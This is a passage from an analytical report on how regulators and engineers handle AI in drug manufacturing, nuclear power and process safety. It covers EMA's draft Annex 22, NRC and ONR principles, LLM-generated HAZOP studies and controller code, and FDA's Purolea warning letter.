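Industry's best argument is that manufacturers already validate variable processes under GMP. Biological assays give slightly different results each time, and human inspectors disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* uses visual inspection as its example. Manufacturers of injections have long had a statistical method for it, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner proposed in 1980. Inspectors examine the same containers many times, and the manufacturer calculates how often they reject each one. A container that they reject at least 70 percent of the time belongs in the "reject zone", and an inspection machine has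 to do at least as well on those containers as people do. By that standard, a network that changed its decision on one borderline tablet in 10,000 would be very consistent.

The comparison with people has limits, though. Inspectors make different mistakes, so a second inspector catches some of what the first missed, whereas a company that uses one model at ten sites repeats the same mistake at all ten. Drapeau also argues that varying output is only part of the problem with LLMs. Manufacturers may be unable to inspect the training data or reconstruct how the model reached an answer, and the vendor may change the model without their knowledge.

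Repeatability is also a poor proxy for those problems, because a manufacturer can often achieve it without making the model any safer. One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and see how much the answers differ. This could improve the "undecided" threshold, but the output varies slightly between runs, so the draft would exclude it. Fixing the seed of the random number generator would make the outputs identical and allow the network to qualify, with the same error rate as before. An ordinary tablet grader could also fail the condition if rounding on a graphics processor changed the last digit of its confidence score. Inspectors would have to decide whether "output" means the score or the accept-or-reject decision.

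### What EMA asked the experts

In an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patients, and how manufacturers can reduce the risk.

EMA held an online workshop on 30 June 2026 to gather evidence, and the drafting group reviewed it behind closed doors the next day. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* lists the questions under six topics. Many concern guardrails, meaning controls around a model that block, correct or flag bad output. EMA asked:

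- how to validate an adaptive model, and how guardrails can stay effective when the model beneath them changes;
- how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations;
- how much human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and whether it is sufficient;
- what evidence would justify relying on guardrails;
- what risks arise when the guardrails run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's control.

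EMA asked whether there are some critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient. It also asked whether the effort needed for these safeguards could become so disproportionate that manufacturers should not use generative AI for certain functions.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics. A speaker from EFPIA, the European drug manufacturers' federation, was to present the topic covering the limits of acceptable use. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and it asked the presenters to report disagreements. Still, the associations chosen to lead the discussion of which uses to forbid represent companies that may want those uses allowed.

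One way to approach EMA's question is to ask what the guardrail would check the LLM's answer against. Suppose an LLM reads a steriliser's record and decides whether the cycle was good enough. A few lines of conventional code can compare the recorded temperature and time with the required values, so reliably that the LLM is unnecessary. Now suppose an LLM decides why a batch became contaminated, and the factory releases the next batch on the strength of its answer. No independent source of the right answer is available in time. A second LLM might check the first, but it may well make the same mistakes, and a fluent explanation can mislead a reviewer. If the answer is wrong, the next batch could harm patients before anyone finds out. EMA asks specifically about uses where faults are hard to detect and the impact on patients is high, and decisions like this are the best candidates for a lasting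 exclusion.

For some tasks between these extremes, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An LLM might search thousands of old deviation reports for similar cases, and a person could read the five it found. But the person would not notice a sixth that it missed, so the factory would have to measure omissions separately.

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

EMA said in February that it expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of the year. According to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the working group planned to give the European Commission a final text by then. The Commission then has to publish it, so factories are unlikely to have a binding version before 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have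 published one by early December.

Annex 11 is further behind. Its draft revision drew about 2,900 comments, which the drafters were still reviewing in the spring, and ECA Academy's list of texts due by the end of 2026 omits it. The 2011 version remains in force. This could cause a gap, because the draft Annex 22 refers to a clause 2.7 that exists only in the revised draft of Annex 11. Annex 15, on process validation, will take longer still. ECA Academy's *Corrigendum* gives a new timetable, with a first draft in December 2026 and publication in April 2028.

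The exclusion of LLMs is therefore only a proposal. A manufacturer that used one in a critical application today would have to satisfy the existing requirements for validation, change control and review by its quality unit. FDA has no annex on AI but enforces similar duties, as it did in an April 2026 warning letter to the drug maker Purolea.

### Would a repeatable LLM meet the other clauses?

A factory could run an open-weight LLM on its own servers, using one of the deterministic serving programs described earlier, and never update the model. The LLM would then be static and give identical outputs for identical prompts. The draft would still exclude it by name, but it presents that exclusion as following from the two conditions, which this LLM meets. Whether the LLM could meet the remaining clauses depends largely on its task, which might be sorting deviation reports into high, medium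 and low risk, or writing an account of each deviation's root cause.

Drapeau argues that users of an LLM cannot prove their test data are independent, because they do not know what the model was trained on. Under the draft, a manufacturer could avoid this problem by collecting test data after training is complete. A report the factory wrote after the model's release cannot have been in the training data. Recurring deviations may produce near-copies of older reports, so the factory would have to check for those. It would also have to keep the test reports away from anyone who adjusts the prompt, because adjusting the prompt also counts as development.

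The two tasks differ more under the confidence clause. When the LLM sorts reports, it calculates a probability for each of the three labels. The factory can check these probabilities on reports whose correct class it knows. About 90 percent of the labels the model assigns with 90 percent confidence should be right. If they are not, the factory can adjust the scores or send more cases to people. When the LLM writes a root cause, it calculates probabilities for each next word, and as Drapeau points out, a false statement can consist entirely of highly probable words.

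The same is true of recorded features. For the sorting task, the factory can delete words from a report and see whether the label changes. This test might have shown that the earlier tool depended on the word "sterile" before the tool reached the packaging site. When an LLM explains its own root-cause analysis, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the LLM reached its answer.

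Describing all the inputs is difficult in both cases. Tablets under a fixed camera vary in a limited number of ways, but staff can describe one leaking pump in countless ways, and even a repeatable LLM may classify two of those descriptions differently. The factory could ask ten employees to report the same incident and count how often the class changes. It should also test its human reviewers this way, since they probably disagree at times and the draft makes their performance the minimum for the model.

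A manufacturer can solve the change-control problem by running the model on its own servers. A vendor's hosted service would solve it only if the contract required the vendor to keep the model unchanged and let the manufacturer verify this.

A repeatable LLM that chooses from a few labels could therefore plausibly meet the clauses, which supports industry's objection to excluding a technology by name. The LLM that writes up root causes would fail the clauses on confidence and features even if its output never varied. Still, a factory that uses an LLM only to choose among three labels may not need an LLM, because a much smaller classifier trained on the factory's own reports could do the same work, and the draft already allows such classifiers.

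## Nuclear power: deterministic safety analysis and AI outside the protection system

European drug regulators want AI models to be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs give identical outputs. Nuclear engineers usually use the word differently. In a deterministic safety analysis, designers suppose that each accident on a fixed list happens, make pessimistic assumptions about the plant, and show that the plant stays within set limits. The calculation leaves out how likely each accident is, although likelihood influences which accidents are on the list.

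### One accident, analysed two ways

Engineers call the listed accidents design-basis accidents. A standard example for a water-cooled reactor is the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe. Under the traditional US method, analysts assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that the fuel gives off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than a standard curve predicts. They also assume that the plant loses its grid connection and suffers the single component failure that would do the most harm, often in an emergency diesel generator. Even then, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), because hotter cladding reacts rapidly with steam and turns brittle.

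The single-failure assumption is a main reason reactors have several copies of their safety equipment. A reactor might have four pressure channels and trip when any two read high. With one channel out for maintenance and another broken, the remaining two can still trip it.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents would occur. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection 0.03 times a year, all its diesel generators then fail in 3 of every 1,000 such losses, and staff fail to restore power in time in one of every five of those cases. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives core damage from this cause about once in 56,000 years. Analysts add up thousands of such sequences, including those with several failures.

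Deterministic analysis and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) each cover problems that the other misses. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, throttled the emergency cooling. A deterministic analysis that assumes one failed component does not cover that combination. A PRA can, but it includes only the sequences its analysts thought of, and some of its failure rates are guesses, so the deterministic limits still apply alongside it.

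The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reconsidering parts of this system. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July. A workshop on 2 December was about whether new reactors should be analysed for the worst credible accident or a worse hypothetical one (Newsroom America, *NRC to Hold Third 'License to Launch' Workshop on New Reactor Licensing*, 2026).

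### Why a risk estimate does not justify probabilistic trip software

A deterministic analysis assumes that once the pressure passes a fixed limit, the reactor trips and the control rods start to fall after a fixed delay. If the trip software could respond differently to the same readings, analysts would have to assume its worst response, and for a learned model they usually can't say what that is.

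Since 1988 the NRC has accepted realistic accident simulations if the applicant accounts for their uncertainty. One statistical method is to run a simulation 59 times with randomly drawn values for quantities such as fuel conductivity. If all 59 results stay within the limit, analysts can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible results would. The same arithmetic applies to tests without failure. The random draws represent what engineers don't know about the plant, but the simulation program always gives the same result for the same values.

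A PRA could in principle include unreliable trip software, just as it includes unreliable valves, but it needs a failure probability for the software. The NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) concluded in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify this probability for an AI component within a system. Given the test counts worked out earlier, their conclusion is too sweeping for a modest reliability claim about a small frozen model, but fair for the far lower failure rates that a reactor trip needs.

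### Software classes and shared errors

International nuclear standards sort functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety, with reactor trip in category A. IEC 60880 covers category A software, and the less demanding IEC 62138 covers B and C. The categories determine the rigour required but, unlike safety integrity levels, set no target failure probability. The United States more simply divides equipment into safety-related and other, and applies IEEE 7-4.3.2 to computers in safety systems.

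IEC 60880 calls for a complete specification, verification by people independent of the developers, and programs that run in a fixed cycle with little variation in timing or memory use. A frozen neural network does well on timing and memory because it performs the same number of calculations for every input. It does not meet the call for a complete specification, for the same reason as the tablet grader.

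Nuclear regulators don't accept rigour alone, because all four channels may run the same program and so contain the same error. The industry learned about such common-cause failures from hardware. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators had to trip the reactor by hand. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment. The NRC responded in 1984 by requiring backup equipment of a different design from the trip system.

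The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended its policy on common-cause failure to software in 1993. Applicants with a digital protection system must assume that a shared error disables it during each accident they analyse. If the result is unacceptable, they need a diverse backup that the same error is unlikely to affect. Since 2023 they may also use risk information to justify other measures. Sizewell B in England backs up its computerised trip system with one built from magnetic logic elements.

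A learned trip model would therefore need a conventional backup that could handle every analysed accident. That might make the model acceptable, but it would also weaken the case for it, since the backup could do the job alone. The remaining benefit would be earlier trips or fewer unnecessary ones, and the owner would have to show that these justify the added complexity. Even conventional digital replacements take years to approve. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, applied in 2022 to modernise the protection systems at its Limerick plant, and Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* reported the NRC's approval in January 2026.

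### What the regulators have said about AI

The 2024 paper from the three regulators sets out principles that are neither requirements nor guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The scale for independence condenses the levels in the NRC's 2023 strategic plan, which run from insight and collaboration, where people decide with the AI's help, to operation and full autonomy. The examples in the lower row of the table are illustrative.

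| | AI informs people | AI acts, with people supervising or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: optimised control and protection algorithms |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: finding training records | Region 2: running the heating in an office building |

In region 3 people have time to check the output, so CNSC, ONR and NRC ask for robust verification. In region 4 they may not have time, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and they accept that some failures would be so serious that AI is very hard to justify.

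They also give an example of an AI tool that looks harmless. It analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, and so does the reactor, which puts extra demands on the protection system. The optimiser that pushed the example reactor closer to its limits had the same effect.

Acceptance by one country's regulator does not bind the others. In Britain the operator must justify safety software by showing that the developers followed excellent practice and by having independent people examine the finished product. The independent examination could in principle accommodate a learned model, since the examiners look at what the software does, but the lack of a specification would again make it difficult to show excellent development practice.

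The NRC has gone furthest in checking its own rules for gaps relating to AI. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) reports that the Southwest Research Institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for the NRC, and identified potential gaps in 71 of the guides. Some guides imply that a person will perform an action. Others could leave AI out of the tests before start-up, or do not address whether a control room must remain habitable if the reactor operates autonomously. The working group preferred to write guidance, and ranked new rulemaking and doing nothing among the less desirable options. Dennis notes that without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

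By late 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need guidance. The two findings are compatible because general rules can cover AI without explaining how to prove compliance. *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, describes the lack of AI-specific US rules as a regulatory void. But even with an AI-specific rule, the evidence about failure rates would still be missing.

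The NRC's website discusses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technology. Two NRC pages on the technology list no approval of AI for a safety function. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also places current uses at nuclear plants outside safety-related work. In a more ambitious project, Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are working on a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

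### Searching the records at Diablo Canyon

The most common AI tools at nuclear plants search documents. In November 2024 the start-up Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its Neutron Enterprise software at Diablo Canyon in California (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Maureen Zawalick, a vice president of the plant's owner PG&E, called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker" (The Markup, *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). PG&E installed it in stages, first for general search and later to summarise the plant's instructions and reports.

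Zawalick told Business Insider (2026) that gathering the documents needed to start one valve repair would normally take about 180 days, and that a team of the same size could do it within 40 days using Neutron. This is PG&E's estimate, and there is no published comparison of the documents each method found.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies offered a shared assistant, NIVA, to the US nuclear fleet (Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026)). NIVA searches the industry's collective records, while Neutron searches a single plant's. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools in 2026 and most had accepted. It added that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn work under human supervision and are not used in plant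 operations.

That separation is only partial. If a search misses the latest drawing of a safety valve, a technician may fit the wrong part, so the search belongs in region 3 even though the software is separate from the controls. Plants can reduce this risk by checking the search results against the document list they already keep for each component. A tool shared by the whole fleet can also repeat one mistake at many reactors, a form of common-cause failure that CNSC, ONR and NRC anticipated.

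Some learned models work closer to the reactor core. Blue Wave AI Labs, which won an International Atomic Energy Agency award with the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear (Southern Nuclear, 2025), forecasts how near the fuel in boiling-water reactors will come to its thermal limits, which cap the heat that each part of the fuel may produce. A poor forecast could lead to a fuel loading that forces operators to reduce power later, but it should not let the fuel exceed its limits as long as operators continue to monitor the core by the established method.

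### Drafting a licence application in a day

The US Department of Energy (DOE) tested a more contentious use. Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would normally need, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert reviewer thought the result was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that still has to go through review.

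The tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. In a typical US pressurised-water reactor, operators keep the coolant at about 2,235 psi, and the safety limit is 2,735 psi. Both figures are correct, so a reviewer who checks each one against a source might pass a sentence that confuses them. A procedure based on that sentence could allow the plant to run with no margin below the safety limit.

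The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites the models' invented facts and tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and warns that even minute errors can compromise safety thresholds. It draws on *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), which also objects that using generative AI in this way oversimplifies licensing. That objection concerns more than accuracy, because engineers who write a safety analysis have to work out why each limit is where it is, and they find contradictions in the design as they go. If they receive a finished chapter, they may check the text without doing that work.

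A DOE spokesperson attributed problems in the draft to the source documents, "not a failure of the tool", and said Gordian's ability to find missing or inconsistent information was an advantage because such faults can go unnoticed through several rounds of human review (Nuclear News). DOE also plans a dedicated tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. DOE's reply answers part of the criticism, but the confusion over limits is a weakness of the tool itself. One chapter and one quoted reviewer can't settle the matter. A better test would plant known contradictions in the source documents, then compare how many an AI-assisted team and an ordinary team find, and how long each takes, including review.

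The reviewers are using AI too. Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said in June that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). When reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power, NRC staff have tried using it to compare the application with precedents and with questions they asked in the past. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), a trade association, planned to pilot a tool that checks documents against regulatory requirements. If similar models draft an application, check it for the applicant and help the regulator review it, all three may miss the same error. The principle of diverse backups applies here as well, and the simplest such backup is an engineer who calculates the important limits without seeing the draft.

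### How 10 CFR 50.59 would screen a tool

10 CFR 50.59 is the nuclear counterpart of management of change in chemical plants. It allows a US operator to alter the plant or the procedures described in its safety analysis report without the NRC's permission if the technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria concern more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents or of equipment malfunctions. Two concern a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed. The last two cover changes to the limits on barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the analysis methods in the report.

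The operator first checks whether a more specific rule governs the change, then screens it for adverse effects on anything the report describes. Only changes that fail this screen need a written evaluation against the eight criteria. If a change meets any criterion, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it.

| Proposed tool | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Assistant that searches plant records | Screens out, because it alters no function or method in the report. Quality-assurance rules still apply to work based on its answers. |
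| LLM that drafts operating procedures | The tool screens out, but staff must screen each new procedure. |
| Learned optimiser for the feedwater that cools the reactor | Needs an evaluation, because it could make an analysed upset more frequent or disturb several systems at once. |
| Learned model that replaces a physics program in the safety analysis | Needs an amendment, unless the NRC has approved the method for that use. |
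| Learned model that trips the reactor | Needs an amendment. |

The optimiser is the hardest case. The operator has to show that it would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of malfunctions. For digital equipment, the NRC accepts a qualitative argument based on design features, the quality of development, and operating experience. A conventional limiter around the optimiser would help with design features, but there is little evidence of development quality or operating experience for the learned model. Each retraining could also require another screening.

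The rule only determines whether the operator needs permission, so a tool that screens out may still be a poor one. The turbine-maintenance AI would probably screen out too, since a separate maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, governs that work. The maintenance rule requires operators to monitor equipment whose failure could trip the reactor, but that monitoring would reveal a mistake by the AI only after the turbine had become less reliable.

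## AI in hazard studies, control code and procedures

The tools that draft nuclear licence applications are not connected to reactors, but engineers rely on the documents they produce. Refineries, chemical works and drug factories can use large language models (LLMs) in the same way, to draft hazard studies, controller programs, specifications and operating procedures. A mistake in one of these can stay in the plant for decades, long after the vendor has withdrawn the LLM that made it.

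### How IEC 61508 classes development tools

IEC 61508 already has rules for offline support tools, which are programs that engineers use while developing a safety function but that do not run as part of it. The standard divides these tools into three classes according to what an error in the tool could do, as described in a presentation on tool qualification by UL (2024), a testing and certification company.

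| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Conventional example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the running code, because the tool's output does not contribute to it | Text editor |
| T2 | Can hide a fault but cannot create one | Program that measures test coverage |
| T3 | Can put a fault into the running code | Compiler |

For T2 and T3 tools, developers need documentation that defines the tool's behaviour, and they must assess how the tool could fail and how heavily they rely on it. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool behaves as documented, from validation or from successful use on similar projects. Without that evidence, they must control the faults the tool might introduce. They must also qualify each new version.

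An LLM that writes controller code belongs in T3, and one that proposes test cases or reviews code belongs in T2. A code-writing LLM can hardly satisfy the evidence requirement for T3 tools, because no document defines which program it will write for a given request, and a vendor may replace the model without notice. Developers therefore have to check each program thoroughly enough to catch the LLM's faults.

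An LLM that drafts a safety requirements specification belongs in T3, because the specification contributes indirectly to the code. If the LLM writes a trip limit of 65 psi instead of 50, the programmer will copy 65 into the program. Read literally, the T1 examples would put the LLM in T1 with the text editor, because they include requirements tools that generate no code. But those examples fit a tool that stores what engineers type, and an LLM composes the text itself.

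The scheme mostly does not cover hazard studies and operating procedures, because writing them is not part of software development. The strictest rules therefore apply to controller code, which is the easiest of the three to check.

### One deviation in a hazard study

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) team considering the deviation "more temperature" in the example reactor might record these entries, among others. The causes come from the literature review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), which lists reasons for high reactor temperature.

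| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water fails while the feed continues | Runaway; the vessel may burst | Alarm; feed valve closes at 50 psi; relief valve opens at 75 psi | Check by layer of protection analysis (LOPA) |
| Stirrer stops while the feed continues, and someone restarts it | Accumulated reactant reacts all at once | Relief valve | Make the interlock close the feed valve when the stirrer stops |
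| Reactant is too concentrated | More heat than the cooling can remove | Alarm; feed valve closes at 50 psi; relief valve opens at 75 psi | Test each delivery before use |

The stirrer entry is the easiest to get wrong. While the stirrer is off, much of the reactant collects without reacting, so the temperature may even fall. Someone reading the drawing might list the reactor's stirrer interlock as a safeguard, but it does not close a feed valve that is already open. An entry that credited the interlock would look complete but leave the plant unprotected against this buildup.

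### LLMs compared with expert studies

A HAZOP of a typical chemical process takes one to eight weeks, according to Elhosary and Moselhi's *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*. An LLM can produce a HAZOP worksheet for about a cent. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini with one prepared by experts. Each model received the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, valves and instruments.

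All four LLMs scored above 86 percent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. An entry can share most of its words with the expert's entry and still be wrong, as the stirrer example shows. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate of 37 percent, only about 13 of those would be valid. The LLMs also leaned heavily towards procedural safeguards, which analysts credit sparingly in a LOPA because they depend on people following instructions. All four were older models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, so current ones may well do better.

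The validity rate reflects the false scenarios the LLMs produced but not the real ones they missed. According to the literature review, omissions may be the more serious error, because a team can delete a false scenario but cannot assess one that nobody raises. The review recommends testing AI tools specifically for omissions and notes that many published demonstrations use simplified cases or old documents.

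Studies of other hazard-analysis methods also found LLMs useful but unreliable. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini apply, on their own, two methods for finding hazards in the interactions between people, equipment and software. Both models had weaknesses, though ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a 2023 study in which 64 percent of an LLM's responses contained useful information, and a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used more elaborate prompting, with multiple steps and worked examples, to study a portable water-production system. Experts on the system judged the output for coverage as well as accuracy, which is a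 better way to find omissions.

The most favourable result comes from machinery, where Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT analyse risks while an expert gave it repeated feedback. ChatGPT eventually agreed fully with the reference answers and also suggested further scenarios. Its agreement may reflect the expert's knowledge more than its own, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. The additional scenarios are stronger evidence of ChatGPT's value.

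### Adding a simulator and automatic checks

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports that asking a language model for a list of hazards often produces output that is inconsistently structured and hard to trace. The Norwegian energy company Equinor avoids part of this problem by using a process simulator to calculate the consequences. In its *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, an engineer or AI agent extracts the equipment and safeguards from the plant's documents. The software then takes a failure from a list, such as loss of cooling or a stuck valve, applies it to a copy of the process model, runs the simulation, and fills in a HAZOP row with the resulting pressures and temperatures.

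The simulated figures are easier to check than an LLM's account of what would happen, but the simulation covers only what its model contains. A model of the Louisville reactor that left out the sugar's decomposition would have shown no runaway. The failures Equinor names also don't include a stopped stirrer or an overly concentrated feed, so a team studying the example reactor would have to add both.

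Equinor treats the output as preparation for a HAZOP team. The team must check every boundary between plant sections, examine any simulation that failed, and record its own decisions separately from the generated rows. Nobody may credit a safeguard in a LOPA without traceable evidence for it.

*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) extends automation to the whole design. Its instructions take AI agents through the process simulation, the piping and instrumentation diagrams, the interlocks, the HAZOP and the sizing of relief devices, with automatic checks and sign-off between stages. They sensibly require the agents to record whatever the software cannot model instead of working around it. However, an automatic check can more easily confirm that every action has an owner than that a scenario is physically correct. If one LLM both designs the stirrer interlock and assesses it as a safeguard, it may make the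 same mistake twice.

Elhosary and Moselhi propose filling in the HAZOP table in advance from past studies. They sorted 1,574 records from an oil pump station in Turkey into 13 groups of causes, nearly half of them valve errors or failures, and would list the most likely causes first. This could save time on routine entries, but the pre-filled table would not include any hazard that earlier teams had not recorded.

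### How often generated control code works

Controller code is easier to judge because engineers can run it. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs 301 programming tasks in Structured Text, a common language for industrial controllers. Two controller engineers had reviewed each task's written requirement and hidden reference program. The test ran each generated program and its reference on the same inputs and compared their outputs after every scan (one pass through the controller's cycle).

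| Method | Programs that compile | Programs correct on every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, all eight LLMs | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| Direct request, GPT-5.5 only | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| Direct request, reference program of up to 20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| Direct request, reference program of more than 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| Direct request and three published methods, averaged | 84.0% | 72.1% |
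| CycleGen, all eight LLMs | 94.9% | 83.3% |

In CycleGen, Chen and colleagues' own method, the LLM first writes tests from the requirement, then writes five programs without seeing those tests. It gets one chance to repair each program that does not compile, and the software picks the program that does best on the tests. Because the same LLM writes the tests and the programs, it can misread the requirement in both.

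Compiling shows only that the controller can run the program. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled and ran but behaved wrongly. The most common errors were in updating outputs (27 percent), in arithmetic or at limits (22 percent), and in timing or the order of operations (16 percent).

Suppose an LLM wrote the example reactor's shutdown program but left out the part that keeps the function tripped until someone presses the reset. The program would compile, and it would close the feed valve at 50 psi. Once the pressure fell, it would reopen the valve and feed the reaction again. The program would pass a test that stopped while the pressure was still high, but it would fail the 32-case test described earlier, because four cases require the valve to stay closed after the pressure has fallen.

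The researchers missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs when they compared only the final outputs of each scenario, and 34 when they compared every fifth scan.

### Tests and formal proofs

Engineers can also check a program formally, with a verifier like those for neural networks. For the shutdown program, it might search for any sequence of inputs that leaves the feed valve open while two transmitters read 50 psi or more. Some verifiers check only a limited number of scans. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes a framework for verifying controller programs. The framework can use MATIEC, an open-source compiler, to translate Structured Text into C for checking. Earlier researchers verified 40 real programs that they had translated in the same way. Such a proof applies to the translated program, so engineers still have to trust that the controller's own compiler treats the original the same way.

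LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, two of the published methods in the comparison, return a verifier's findings to the LLM so that it can correct its code. Chen and colleagues say the two methods' published success rates are hard to compare because the task sets and acceptance criteria differ. The comparison left out the formal checks, so the table gives no success rate for formally verified programs.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues rebuilt another system, SemaPLC, which checks the specification, compilation and running behaviour, and used it with GPT-4o. Its checker accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the comparison with the reference, and rejected 42 that passed it.

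### Why the author need not be deterministic

An LLM may write a different shutdown program each time an engineer asks for one, as a human programmer would. This does not affect the 32-case test, which checks one fixed program and gives the same result each time it is repeated. The plant then installs the program that passed, and the LLM does not affect how it runs. Mandl and colleagues recommended this arrangement.

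Unless a check catches every fault, the error rate of the program's author still matters. GPT-5.5 produced about 84 correct programs per 100 requests and 12 that compiled but failed. If a check missed 22 percent of the faulty programs, as comparing every fifth scan did, about 3 percent of the accepted programs would be wrong. For the longest programs, at the average rates of all eight LLMs, the share would be nearly 10 percent. An LLM is therefore much better suited to writing a small shutdown program, where an engineer can check every case, than a long sequence for starting up a plant.

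A verifier cannot correct a wrong specification. If the specification wrongly gives the trip limit as 65 psi, a correct verifier will still pass a program that trips at 65 psi. The 32 tests missed the broken-wire fault because they were derived from the program. If an LLM writes both the program and the properties to prove, it can likewise make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed. An engineer should therefore write the properties from the hazard study, preferably before anyone generates code.

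### The Purolea warning letter

No compiler checks specifications and procedures for errors, so their quality depends on the people who review them. The clearest regulatory case involves Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent it a warning letter, published as *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026.

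Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Its owner told FDA investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each batch. FDA found that the company had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with good manufacturing practice. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

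The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without validating the production process. When they pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known this was a legal requirement because the AI agent "never told" her.

FDA did not prohibit Purolea from using AI, but if the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. Although Purolea had already stopped making drugs, FDA still wanted to know how it would show that the products on the market met their specifications. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before restarting production.

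The company's use of AI was one failing among many. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading-bay door that opened the manufacturing area to the outside. The company had released drugs without testing them for microbes, had not tested its ingredients adequately, and had not reviewed batch records before release. It would probably have broken the rules without AI. The letter also does not identify an error in any particular AI-written document, so it is poor evidence about how well AI agents write procedures.

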